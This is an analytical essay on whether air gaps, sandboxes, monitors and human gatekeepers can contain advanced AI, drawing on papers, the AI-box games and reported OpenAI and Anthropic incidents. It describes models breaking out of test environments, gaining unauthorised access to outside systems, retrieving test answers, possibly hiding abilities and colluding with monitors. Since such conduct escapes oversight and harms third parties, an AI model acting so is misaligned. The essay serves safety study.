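*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, by Manuel Alfonseca and five co-authors, tries to replace such judgements with a proof. Its conclusion depends on its definition of containment. The paper treats a superintelligence as a program, *R*, that takes in a description of the state of the world, *D*, and acts on the world according to the result. The superintelligence is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that running *R* on *D* will harm people, and lets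 it act otherwise.

The words "lets it act otherwise" make the dilemma of use part of the definition. A machine that nobody ever switches on harms no one, but it is not contained in this sense, because its owners have blocked its harmless actions too.

A strategy of this kind needs a harm-checker that, given any program and any input, correctly determines in finite time whether running the program would harm people. The harm-checker has to predict the result in isolation, because running the program unconfined to find out might cause the harm.

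Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Computer scientists call this the halting problem. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a programmer had a perfect stop-checker. The programmer could then write a contrary program that reads the text of any program, uses the stop-checker to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text, and does the opposite. The contrary program runs for ever if the prediction is that the other program stops, and stops if the prediction is that it runs for ever. When the contrary program is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the stop-checker predicts it will do, so the stop-checker cannot be perfect.

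Alfonseca and his co-authors then connect stopping with harm. For any program *T* that has no effect on the outside world, one can write a longer program that runs *T* and, if *T* finishes, does something harmful, such as wiping a hospital's records. The longer program harms people if and only if *T* stops, so a perfect harm-checker could examine it to determine whether *T* stops. Turing had shown that no program can do this for every *T*, and therefore a perfect harm-checker can't exist.

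Suppose *T* goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. To decide whether the longer program would ever wipe the hospital's records, the checker would have to settle the conjecture, and a programmer could use any number of other mathematical problems instead.

To cover AI, the proof also assumes that a superintelligence could run any program on any input and could take at least one harmful action. Both assumptions are reasonable for a general-purpose machine that can act on the world. It follows that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

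### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is a statement about all programs at once. In the notation that Arbital borrows for security, it says

¬∃*c* ∀*r* Correct(*c*, *r*),

which means that there is no checker *c* that is right about every program *r*. Somebody who wanted to show that a particular machine will defeat every checker would need a different statement,

∃*r* ∀*c* Wrong(*c*, *r*),

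which means that there is some program *r* about which every checker is wrong. For a given program running on a given input, this is false. The program either harms people or doesn't. Consider two very stupid checkers, one that always replies "harmful" and one that always replies "harmless". One of them is right about this case. People may have no idea which, but their difficulty is ignorance about one machine, and the theorem doesn't say whether they can overcome it.

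Restricting the question to one machine isn't quite enough to avoid the impossibility, because a single general-purpose program can run all the others if it receives the right inputs, provided that the inputs and memory have no limit. Real computers have finite memory. One with *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs undisturbed it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, a checker could follow it until then. In practice, even 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could check this way. The obstacle is the number of states, and the halting problem leaves open whether a cleverer method could get around it in a useful case.

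The paper's example of busy beavers shows the difference between general and particular cases. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols before it stops as any program with the same number of internal states can. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether the best five-state candidate, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was a busy beaver. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that it was.

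A harm-checker could also err on the side of caution, approving only the programs it could prove harmless and refusing the rest, including many that would have done no damage. The theorem rules out a checker that never makes either kind of mistake, but not one that is merely too strict. Engineers already use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a desired property, in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. The paper argues that this works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would have to take in the state of the world to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about what people will want from the machine, and they could choose to want less.

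An air gap blocks network traffic, harmless or harmful, without predicting what a message will do. The theorem applies instead to whoever decides what may cross the gap, such as the engineer who reviews the AI's programs before a customer installs them. It applies just as much to first-line design. Rice's theorem, a 1953 extension of Turing's result that the paper also uses, implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as harmlessness. Designers can still make progress because they don't have to accept an arbitrary program and can choose one they understand, if they know how to build it.

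The paper is more moderate than its title. It allows for approximate solutions with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. It also notes that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that a smartphone app won't start a nuclear war. It is "not obvious" whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and computability theory can't answer that question. The theorem refutes any promise of a universal checker with no risk of error, but a developer who hopes to keep one machine behind an air gap for six months isn't promising that.

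### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky began his role-playing games because he kept having the same argument. Someone would propose keeping an AI in sealed hardware with a single line of communication to its programmers. He would reply that humans are not secure, and the other person would insist that nothing the AI said could persuade them to let it out. So he offered to play the AI and to pay the gatekeeper $10 if he failed.

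The players talk in private for at least two hours. Under the rules Yudkowsky later wrote down, the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases the AI. It doesn't count if the gatekeeper types the words by mistake, and the AI player may not offer real money or favours. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up. Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree.

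Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper against Yudkowsky in March 2002, and David McFadzean did so in July, with $20 at stake. Both released him. Yudkowsky then played three more games and was released in three of the five overall, according to Armstrong. Bloom and Multicore list 26 more games with Corwin as the AI but don't say how many he won.

Yudkowsky rightly calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He succeeded in three of five games, a sample so small that the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. The players were also not a random sample. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers came to him, and his stated policy after the first two games was to accept only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Corwin approached his own subjects. We can't infer much from either group about the staff of a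 laboratory, whom an employer could select and train for the job.

The secrecy is a more serious problem. Yudkowsky withholds the transcripts because he thinks doubters who read one would say that they would not have been convinced, and they can't be sure of that if they don't know what happened. This is an understandable tactic in an argument, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the players kept to the rules, or what the gatekeepers thought they were deciding. Nobody can tell whether the gatekeepers would have made the same decision if a release had had real consequences. The first two games also took place before most of the rules existed, although Yudkowsky says that he had kept to the ones for the AI player.

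The games are most useful as a reply to people who are sure that no conversation could make them open the box. Some such people did open it after talking to another human, and a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky. On the other hand, a real gatekeeper would have far more to lose than $20. Under the rules, one person also decided alone whether to release the AI and couldn't consult colleagues. Yudkowsky suggested trying a committee of gatekeepers, all or most of whom the AI would have to convince, but said he didn't have time to run such games himself. A laboratory that required several people to agree would be closer to that untried version.

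### Systems of limited ability

The main reply to all these arguments is that little follows from them about systems with limited abilities. Suppose that each barrier has a threshold of ability above which an AI would get past it. The pessimists give reasons to think that every practical barrier has such a threshold and that a superintelligence would be above it, but they don't say where the threshold lies. To conclude that an air gap will fail around the software-writing AI, one also needs to show that this AI is above the threshold, which arguments about superintelligence can't do.

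The pessimists largely accept this. In the imaginary conversation with which Yudkowsky introduces his games, the speaker who takes his side grants that a sealed box might work for an AI that is dumber than a human. Armstrong goes further and recommends physical boxing "in all cases", even though he thinks it insufficient. A well-designed box, he argues, would leave an oracle with persuasion as its only way out, and closing off the physical routes is a real achievement. He puts most trust in simple obstacles. A very clever AI might hack an advanced electronic lock, but it couldn't kick down a wall without limbs. (Even a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics.)

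Armstrong also gives a reason for preferring a boxed oracle to an AI that acts on its own. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an independent AI to have different values, so they would disagree about what made it safe, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. A safe oracle is therefore much simpler to ask for, although Armstrong admits that the details are awkward. An instruction to stay in the box would have to cover modified copies of the AI, and allow waste heat to leave while forbidding a laser beam. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, likewise found that even an AI confined to answering questions presents considerable difficulties.

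A barrier can still fail against an AI with limited abilities. OpenAI's models got past the controls around them during hacking tests without being superintelligent, so some barriers evidently don't take much capability to defeat. Developers have to keep comparing each system with the specific barrier around it, because an AI still in training may be unable to get past the barrier in March but able to by June.

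## The view that isolation can be relied on, at least for a time

Bostrom and Armstrong base their doubts on how clever a superintelligence would be, while other writers start from the limits it would face however clever it was. The boldest of these are Vermeer and Heitzenrater, researchers at the American think tank RAND. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025), they offer the hypothesis that computation, information theory and physics limit a superintelligence as they do everyone else, so engineers might be able to build safeguards that even the most capable AI would struggle to overcome. They don't expect perfect containment, but they think good safeguards might block some of what an AI tries to do, slow it down and expose it.

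They want AI researchers to borrow from security engineering, which uses a precise description of what an attacker can do, called a threat model. Engineers choose building blocks, such as ciphers, whose strength comes from mathematics or physics, combine them under fixed rules, and add working practices that keep the system usable. Under this approach, a superintelligence is one more threat model, although an extreme one. Yudkowsky leaves much the same exercise to the second stage of his plan.

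### What no intelligence can do

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their idea with a story in which Alice and Bob want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to intercept. AIvan becomes more powerful at each step, at first able to find stored keys and by the end able to invent new physics. The defenders respond by adding layers of protection, moving their keys offline, putting up Faraday shielding, and adopting encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally they turn to the one-time pad, a very old kind of code that uses a random key as long as the message.

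The one-time pad is the clearest example of a barrier that intelligence can't weaken. Suppose Alice wants to send the digit 7, and she and Bob already share a secret random digit, 5. She adds the two to get 12 and sends only the last digit, 2. Bob knows the key, so he can work back to 7. AIvan sees the 2, which could have come from a 7 with the key 5, from a 3 with the key 9, or from any other digit with exactly one matching key. All ten keys were equally likely. If *M* is the message and *C* is what Alice sends, then

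P(*M* = *m* | *C* = *c*) = P(*M* = *m*),

which means that seeing *C* tells AIvan nothing about *M* that it didn't already know. A longer message needs a new random digit for each of its own digits. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved in the 1940s that this secrecy is perfect as long as the key is truly random, stays secret and is never used twice.

Most safeguards have weaker foundations. An ordinary cipher with a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, far too many for any computer to try one by one. But nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, and a superintelligence might be good at finding shortcuts. A Faraday cage relies on the theory of electromagnetism, which is about as well established as anything in science, but it also relies on people keeping the door shut. As AIvan grows more powerful, the defenders therefore have more reason to prefer safeguards that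 are impossible to break over those that are merely very hard to break.

But the story is a poor model of an AI in a box. Alice and Bob trust each other, and AIvan is outside their conversation. A boxed AI is at one end of the conversation, so even a perfect code can't stop it from telling Bob something harmful. Cryptography also doesn't help if the software-writing AI hands over a program with a hidden flaw, because there is no secret to protect. The story fits better if the AI has already escaped and is looking for passwords.

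Vermeer is much less hopeful about acting that late. In a separate paper on a rogue AI that has already spread around the world, he concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably. Drastic action against the internet would severely disrupt essential services and probably wouldn't stop the AI completely. A specialised AI built to hunt it down is still speculative and could itself get out of control. These limits make safeguards already in place more valuable.

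The more practical part of Vermeer and Heitzenrater's argument concerns delay and detection. Each layer costs the attacker time, computing power or energy, and gives the defenders another chance to notice. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each attempt to get out succeeds with probability *s*, that the staff catch the AI and stop it for good with probability *d*, and that otherwise it tries again. The chance that it gets out before anybody stops it is

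*s* / (*s* + *d*).

If nobody is watching, *d* is zero and the AI eventually gets out, however small *s* is, as Bostrom predicted. If *s* is 1 per cent and *d* is 19 per cent, it has only a 5 per cent chance of ever getting out, although the barrier is no stronger. But in the model, the AI keeps making attempts that people can recognise. A patient AI might instead wait for an opportunity with a much better ratio of *s* to *d*, such as when the technician plugs in the wrong cable.

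### People are weaker than physics

Critics reply that attackers rarely need to overcome the physical barrier itself, because the people and systems around it are much easier to exploit. Around 2010, the Stuxnet worm, which was written by humans, damaged Iranian centrifuges even though an air gap protected their control systems. Similarly, a one-time pad is useless if a convincing caller persuades someone to read out the key. Critics therefore see little reason to assume that existing safeguards would hold against a superintelligence. They also doubt that there would be enough time, because developers would have to review the safeguards again as AI improved, and a thorough review could take longer than the next jump in ability. Protecting every power station and water supply that an escaped AI might attack would also be far harder than protecting one laboratory.

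Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that an AI could get around security measures through people, but they suggest that persuasion is "not assured". The person may refuse and tell somebody, so an AI that relies on persuasion is more likely to be noticed. Developers can also require several people to approve an action, or split a key among, for example, five people so that any three can reconstruct it but two together learn nothing about it.

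If an AI has a 30 per cent chance of persuading any one person, and five people decide independently, its chance of persuading all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. But their decisions may not be independent, since colleagues with the same training, employer and deadline may well fall for the same argument. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the AI has found an argument that would work on anybody, its overall chance of success rises to about 5.2 per cent, and adding a sixth person would barely reduce it.

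Requiring several people to agree is a good defence against an AI that has to talk them into breaking a rule, but it helps less if the AI can get what it wants while everyone follows the rules. For example, five reviewers may all approve a program in good faith because none of them can see the flaw. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's reply doesn't cover this case, the one that worries Carlsmith most.

### Strategies that people can neither foresee nor recognise

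Carlsmith gives isolation a large but temporary role. He thinks that restricting an AI's options is most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent. He expects people to also need a mature science of AI motivation by the time they build a full superintelligence, because an advanced AI might use what he calls superhuman strategies. These are ways of seeking power that people could not have thought of themselves, or can't recognise as a problem while the AI is carrying them out.

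He compares the safeguards to a prison's bars and guards. The bars, like an air gap, have to block every route in advance, so a plan that nobody foresaw may get around them. The guards have an easier job because they only need to recognise an escape when they see one, but a plan that looks innocent gets past them too. In the model of repeated attempts, such a plan brings *d* close to zero, and the delay that Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope for no longer leads to detection.

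Vermeer and Heitzenrater could answer that even a brilliant player can't win from some positions. The best chess program can't checkmate a beginner if it has only its king left. This is certain because chess has a complete list of legal moves. Nobody has such a list for a building full of computers and the people who work there, so a developer can't be sure that the AI has no way to escape.

Even if reviewers would recognise every harmful action they saw, random checks like Armstrong's can miss a plan that needs only one such action. Reviewers might also notice too late if the AI takes all its harmful steps within a few seconds. Carlsmith considers these practical difficulties less fundamental, because AI reviewers are cheaper and faster than human ones and more can be run with more computing power.

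Carlsmith distinguishes between trusted and untrusted reviewers, following work on AI control by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024). Trusted reviewers, such as humans and very weak models like GPT-4, are those that developers can safely assume are not plotting to undermine the safety measures. Another copy of the AI under review is untrusted, since it might cooperate with the original. Developers can make collusion harder, for example by restricting communication between the two, or by inserting outputs they know to be bad and checking that the reviewer reports them. But a superintelligence might collude in ways that nobody could foresee or recognise, and Carlsmith calls relying on untrusted help in that situation "extremely dicey".

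He concludes that building a secure box for a superintelligence would probably require superhuman help from something other than the AI in the box. He thinks people might get that help in stages. They would first restrict AIs of roughly human ability well enough to prevent them from taking over, then use them to improve security, oversight and the understanding of AI motivation. Isolation that works for a few years would be very valuable under this plan, because the work done in that time could reduce the need for isolation.

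The plan depends on AIs that are capable enough to help but not capable enough to defeat the precautions. Carlsmith admits that a system's abilities would probably be uneven, so in some areas it might find strategies that people can't detect long before it was superintelligent overall. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI used a team of 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations. Being good at mathematics doesn't make a system good at escaping. If the report is right, though, a developer can no longer assume that people will be able to follow everything a system does because it is worse than they are at other things.

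Carlsmith also says that a barrier can be useful without holding every time. In the earlier example, a penalty for failure raised the chance of success that an AI needed from 40 to 70 per cent. With that penalty, even a barrier that failed six times in ten would deter it. Carlsmith is wary of punishing AIs, for moral and practical reasons, and would rather make the permitted option more attractive. If that option is worth 70 instead of 40, the AI again needs a 70 per cent chance of success, even with no penalty for failure. He expects such rewards to work best for weaker AIs, because an AI that could easily take over could also take the reward.

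### A sealed room that removes the motive

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter use isolation for a different purpose in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). They want it to leave the AI with no reason to influence the outside world.

Their agent works in episodes of limited length. A human operator sits in a sealed room with the computer, reads what the agent produces and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If an episode has *m* steps, the agent chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

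*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ,

where *r*₁ is the reward at the first step, and so on. It gives no weight to rewards in later episodes. The operator can't open the door without ending the episode.

If the software-writing AI works in this way, it would gain nothing by hiding code in a program to rent computers on its behalf once the operator had taken the program outside. By then the episode would be over and its rewards settled, and nothing that happened outside could change them.

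In terms of the earlier inequality, an ordinary air gap lowers *p*, the chance that an attempt to get out succeeds, whereas the sealed room lowers *S*, the value of success, until it is no greater than *N*, the value of the best option within the rules. If *S* equals *N* and failure (*F*) is worse than either, the required chance of success, (*N* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*), is exactly 1, and even an attempt that was certain to succeed would gain the agent nothing.

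The sealed room makes isolation part of the first-line design, which blurs the distinction between design and fallback. Yudkowsky wants an AI that would be harmless without an air gap, with the air gap added in case he is wrong about the AI, whereas the agent in the sealed room is harmless because it is isolated. A single mistake, such as the technician running a cable into the room during an episode, would give the agent both a way to reach the outside world and a reason to do so, because outside events could then affect its reward. The design also fails the omnipotence test, since an agent that could reach through the walls during an episode could seize control of its own reward.

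Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove their result for an idealised agent that compares many possible models of the world with what it observes, and they assume that the true model is among them. They also have to deal with mistaken models, which could lead the agent to believe that its reward depends on some event outside the room. This might happen if such a model had predicted every past reward correctly. The agent would then have a motive to interfere with the outside world even if the room were perfectly isolated.

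Their solution is to make the agent favour models that need less memory. A model that ties reward to outside events has to keep track of those events as well as the room, so they assume that any accurate model of this kind needs more memory than the true model. By making the preference strong enough, they can bring the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models as close to 1 as they like. They also prove that its rewards will eventually be at least as high as those of a human who sometimes acts in its place during training.

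The theorem shows only that the agent will eventually give up its mistaken models, as "asymptotically" in the title suggests. It gives no date for this, and the agent could be dangerous until then. No real computer could run the idealised agent at full scale. Developers of current systems would also have to ensure that training produced a system whose only goal was reward in the present episode, and MIRI's warning about systems that score well while pursuing a different goal applies here too.

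Even if everything works, the operator is inside the room with the agent. The agent has no reason to persuade the operator to open the door, but it still has a strong reason to seek high scores from them. It might write a program that looks excellent to someone who can't yet test it on real systems. The sealed room could therefore remove the agent's motive to escape without preventing it from writing bad software.

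### How companies combine the layers

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose pursuing two lines of defence against a misaligned model at the same time. Better training and oversight are meant to produce a model that shares its developers' aims. Monitoring and limits on access are meant to prevent harm if the model is misaligned anyway, and here developers would treat it much as a company would treat an employee it didn't trust. The plan assumes that AI abilities won't make large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort behind them, which would give developers time to strengthen both lines. It restricts connected systems, so it doesn't depend on an air gap.

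OpenAI relies on isolation more heavily, at least while it is training a model. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says that alignment alone can't yet be relied on to prevent harm during research, so it makes isolation and monitoring the main protections at that stage. In Yudkowsky's terms, this makes isolation the main defence instead of a fallback.

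Three barriers surround a model in training. A sandbox limits what the model's programs may do, a virtual machine separates the work from the physical computer, and controls at the edge of the network keep the whole cluster of machines off the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the network controls are meant to ensure that taking over one job or one supporting service is not enough for an attacker to reach the internet or the company's other networks.

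OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually attack these barriers. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that the models got past some of the barriers and that the company resumed frontier training with stronger defences.

Carlsmith says a test of this kind needs attackers that are about as capable as the AI the barriers have to hold and that try their hardest, in an environment that resembles the real one in every way that matters. OpenAI can hardly find more capable attackers than its own best models. It is less certain that they will try their hardest, because they are untrusted by Carlsmith's definition. Any weakness they report gives the developers something definite to repair, but if they report none, the barriers may be sound, or the models may have missed a weakness or kept quiet about one. This uncertainty will matter more if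 OpenAI is right that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

The central system for stopping jobs is Control Room, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes as tracking all the research jobs in which a model produces output. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how the system works. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking at every step. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

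Control Room has two features that a simple off-switch might lack. It works even if a researcher forgot to include a way of stopping their program. Also, if Control Room breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses requests until Control Room is working again. The second feature currently covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research.

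If 10,000 agents each produced 100 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, usually part of a word), they would produce 35 million tokens in the 35 seconds before the stop took full effect, or roughly as much text as 250 novels. Control Room can't recall messages that agents sent before it blocked further ones.

The decision to stop may take much longer than the stop itself. In August 2026, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the work if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If both periods ran in full, the 35 seconds for the stop itself would be about 1 per cent of the total. The automatic stop that OpenAI had in place by November avoids this wait if a model in training reaches the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports an incident in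 September that shows why this might help: monitoring detected a problem within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours more to stop the job.

### How far this is from an air gap

OpenAI's training arrangements serve nearly the same purpose as an air gap, but their three barriers are software and network controls. A wrong setting in such controls could have the same effect as plugging in the cable did in the story of the technician. The SL5 draft standard goes further, with an air-gapped network and radio shielding.

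The larger gap opens once staff start to use the model.

| Stage at OpenAI | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines with no internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | A much wider range of users, tasks and systems | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation afterwards |

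Before a model leaves the isolated environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests replay records of earlier programming work to see how the new model behaves. The company calls letting staff use the model a major change in risk, because the model's actions can then directly affect the systems that OpenAI uses to build and run its AI. A model with hidden aims that the tests miss would gain access to those systems before the public can use it. The isolation therefore lasts only as long as the research stage, and its value depends largely on what the developers learn about the model during that time.

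Anthropic took the narrower step of cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations after its model Claude worked around restrictions on websites, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Europa Press reports in *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) that the cut applies to all evaluations until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic had already announced limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its models' weights, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Those limits mainly protect against theft and, like the cap in the SL5 draft, would do little to stop a short message.

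Disconnecting evaluations from the internet keeps a model from harming real websites while Anthropic tests it, but also makes the tests less like the work customers will give it. Developers can build imitation websites for the model to use, but they can't be sure it will behave the same way on real ones until they reconnect it.

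## Whether anyone can know what the system is capable of

Anyone who builds a fallback has to decide how strong an opponent it should withstand. Yudkowsky accepts this for the second stage of his plan, but Arbital warns that people will struggle to be extremely confident of an upper limit on an advanced AI's power or a lower limit on its reaction time. Vermeer and Heitzenrater need such limits because a threat model consists of them. Bostrom and Armstrong expect a superintelligence to exceed any limit people had planned for. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well people can judge the limits of a system's abilities.

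Saying that an AI's power is realistic and bounded involves at least five assumptions:

- The known channels are all the channels.
- The capability estimate was right when somebody made it.
- The estimate is still right.
- The system did not hide abilities during testing.
- People can respond faster than harm spreads.

### Channels that nobody listed

An air gap closes the network connections that its builders know about. If the AI has another path out, the air gap can work as designed and still fail to contain it, and nobody will have much reason to look for a leak. A Faraday cage has no effect on a path that doesn't use radio.

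A well-known example of an unplanned channel comes from an experiment with ten transistors. In 2002, Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate. The transistors sat on a board of electronic switches. A computer set the switches to connect them in some pattern, measured the output, and bred new patterns from the ones that scored best. The target was 25,000 swings a second, without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. The score was

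*a* + *k* × (*L* / *H*) × (*T* − |*T* − *f*|).

Here *a* is the strength of the output and *f* is its average frequency over 20 measurements, which together took about two thousandths of a second. *L* and *H* are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, *T* is the target frequency and *k* is a constant. The fraction raises the score when the frequency is steady, and the last bracket raises it when the frequency is close to the target. At 60 hertz or below, where mains hum could be mistaken for oscillation, the score was just *a*.

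Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so in early trials the search had nothing to improve on. To get the search started, Layzell used the term *a* as a compromise, rewarding any strong output, even noise.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs, and those waves happened to be stable enough over two thousandths of a second to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

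The circuits came to depend on other things nobody had planned. In earlier experiments, some had worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because they used it as a path to earth. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite heavy filtering of the power supply. The circuits didn't oscillate in simulation, even when the researchers included all the stray capacitance they expected.

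Bird and Layzell point out that the author of a simulation decides in advance which parts of the surroundings can matter, whereas a physical circuit can use any of them. A list of channels has the same weakness, because it contains only what its writers thought relevant. In the experiment, a real search went outside such a list without needing any intelligence.

The evolved radio shows that competent people can overlook a channel, but it is not evidence that an AI would escape, and it doesn't show how often an AI would find such a channel. The transistors had no goal and no model of the room, and they picked up signals without sending anyone a message. The search could also rewire its own hardware and physically test every version. Bird's *Towards Epistemically* attributes the result to the relaxing of many conventional engineering constraints. Training a language model, by contrast, changes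 numbers in software, on digital chips that engineers design to ignore small electrical disturbances.

The channels overlooked in 2026 were ordinary internet connections. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a wrong setting had left them online.

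Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what its models had done. The search missed some tests that had also been online, including one from January that contained the fourth case. Anthropic discovered that case only in August, while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious. Developers can be wrong about the barrier as well as the AI, and a better estimate of Claude's abilities would not have revealed the open connection.

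### Finding an upper limit

If a system passes a test, it can do at least that much. The designer of a fallback needs to know the most it can do, which is harder to establish because a system may fail a task for reasons other than lack of ability. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard test software and 100 per cent with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Somebody who had seen only the first result might have thought that the model couldn't do much of the test.

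Testers can also run out of hard tasks. In June, METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without writing more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on past trends and some information from Anthropic as well as the tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

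A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates strong ones from stronger ones. Developers may then rely on opinion. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic based its judgement of the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In a summary of that review published in May 2026, METR criticised the small sample and the coarse questions, and said Anthropic had counted one missing answer, about 6 per cent of the total, as a "no".

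METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion because evidence that appeared after the model's release supported it. The estimate was probably right when Anthropic made it, but Anthropic had not shown that it was. Someone has to decide how strong a barrier to build before such evidence exists.

If the estimate of an AI's capabilities is too low, the missing cable still prevents it from sending data that way, but the people who maintain the air gap and review what crosses it are more vulnerable because they have prepared for a weaker opponent. The designers of a Faraday cage have to guess how strong a signal the hardware could give off and how faint a signal would be harmless, and they can be wrong about either.

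In July, OpenAI discovered that it had underestimated its models in this way, in the hacking tests that ended with the break-in at Hugging Face. It had left out the filters it normally puts around released models because it wanted to measure the most they could do. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* reports that the models were looking for the test's answers and got them from Hugging Face's working systems. The isolated environment was too weak to contain the abilities that the test was meant to measure.

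This kind of test is circular. To learn the most a system can do, testers have to let it try its hardest, but they need to know how much it can do before they can build a suitable barrier around it. They can leave a wide margin for error, but they also have to estimate how wide it should be.

OpenAI had also misjudged what to monitor. It had concentrated on staff use of its best models and on its largest training runs, and had not covered every task in which a model used tools. Monitoring is supposed to help when a barrier fails, but it can do so only for the tasks it covers.

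OpenAI was more cautious with its next estimate. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a model not involved in the July incident, might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the level at which misuse could cause severe real-world harm, so it tightened the requirements for work with the model. It cited both this finding and the July incident as its reasons for strengthening its safeguards. A developer that acts on the highest level of ability it can't rule out will sometimes spend money on unnecessary protection, but it is less likely to discover the system's real abilities through an escape.

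### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

An estimate of an AI's capabilities can be correct on the day of the test and wrong by the time anybody relies on it. An air gap doesn't weaken as the AI learns, but the AI may become better at exploiting mistakes in how people maintain the gap. A Faraday cage doesn't change either, and nothing about it will show that its designers' assumptions no longer hold.

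When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 per cent, while people could solve all its puzzles, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 per cent on the standard version, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 per cent, a result that Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). A developer that allowed for a tenfold improvement in March, thinking this was cautious, would have planned for a score of about 10 per cent.

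The figures may make the underlying progress look more abrupt than it was. If most puzzles in a test are about equally hard, a modest improvement can let a model solve many more of them. Solving puzzles is also a different skill from getting past a barrier. But a barrier may also have a threshold, in which case a modest improvement could be enough to defeat it.

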